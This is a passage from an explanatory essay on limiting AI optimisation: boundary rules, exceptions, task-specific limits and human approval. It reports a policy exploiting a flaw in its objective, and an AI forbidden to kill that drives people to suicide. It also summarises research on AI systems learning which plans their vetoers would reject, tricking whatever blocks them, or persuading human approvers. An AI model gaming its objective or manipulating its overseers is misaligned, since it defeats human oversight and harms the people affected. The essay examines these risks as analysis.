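Suppose an uninformed person can't tell 1,000 policies apart. In fact, 899 are ordinary, with a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0. Another 100 are helpful, with a true value of 0.8 and a score of 1. The last one exploits a flaw in the objective, so its true value is 0 but its score is 2. The expected true value is then:

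| Strength of optimisation $\lambda$ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.004 |

The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies that look equally good in advance differ in their true value. Under these assumptions, however little information the designers can supply, some objective and some value of $\lambda$ produce a better result than acting without information. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which could be tiny, or a way to find the right $\lambda$. Designers who increase $\lambda$ step by step could go past the useful range before they notice, much as they could when they lower the penalty for impact. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI's capability limits the value it can produce.

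### Exceptions, separate tasks and human approval

Designers could recover some of the lost value by listing exceptions, as the law does when it permits killing in self-defence. A boundary rule might permit any medical treatment the patient has agreed to. Someone would then have to decide what counts as treatment, how much a patient has to understand and who may agree on behalf of a baby. Each exception also gives an optimiser another possible loophole. Barrington mentions an AI that is forbidden to kill but makes people so miserable that they kill themselves, and a badly worded exception for medicine could have similar results.

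Another remedy is to write separate limits for each task. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an automated medical research system could have a limit on the "pathological potency" of the molecules it identifies. A strict enough limit could also exclude cancer drugs. Mechlorethamine, one of the earliest, is a nitrogen mustard that armies developed as a chemical weapon. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh a molecule's danger against its benefit to patients.

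For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, with a smaller set of core rules for situations outside the car's normal conditions. Ranking the rules also requires value judgements, such as whether a car should cross into the wrong lane when that is the only way to avoid a cyclist. But these judgements concern one familiar activity, so people can settle them without agreeing on what a good future looks like.

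Some useful tasks may not fit this approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes research on turning part of what an AI has learned into formally verified code, and compares this to a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the way they recognise their own mother. Safety rules for a whole system can sometimes avoid this problem. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit people, for example, without specifying exactly what a person looks like to its camera.

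Human approval is the most flexible remedy. An AI could act freely below a physical limit and ask people before exceeding it. The limit can then be rough, because flagging a harmless action only leads to an unnecessary question. Bajgar and Horenovsky similarly want an AI to ask for help, or choose a clearly permissible alternative, whenever it is unsure whether a plan is allowed. People's time restricts how often it can ask. If an AI takes a million actions a day and asks about one in 10,000, people have to review 100 requests a day. If it asks about one in 100, they have to review 10,000, and they will probably start approving most of them without much thought. Missing a harmful action is a more serious mistake, and it could happen with a persuasive message, which might never come near a physical limit.

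An AI may also treat approval as an obstacle. Barrington describes a system in which one module maximises reward and another vetoes unacceptable risks, and expects the first to learn to abandon plans the second would veto. Bajgar and Horenovsky warn against this kind of arrangement, because a system that pursues only its task has an incentive to trick whatever blocks it. The danger is greater if the veto is held by people the AI can persuade.

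Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest having the AI predict the consequences of each plan and then deciding at random whether to carry it out. If nobody carries out the plan, a later panel with better AI tools can judge the prediction without having lived through the plan's effects. This might reduce the incentive to manipulate the judges, though they still consider the problem open.

Requiring approval also means deciding who has to give it. If each person decides only about their own vaccination, the AI could vaccinate everyone who agrees, but they may be too few to stop the disease. If governments decide for their citizens, some people will receive a vaccine they refused. If everyone affected has to agree to the whole campaign, a single refusal will stop it.
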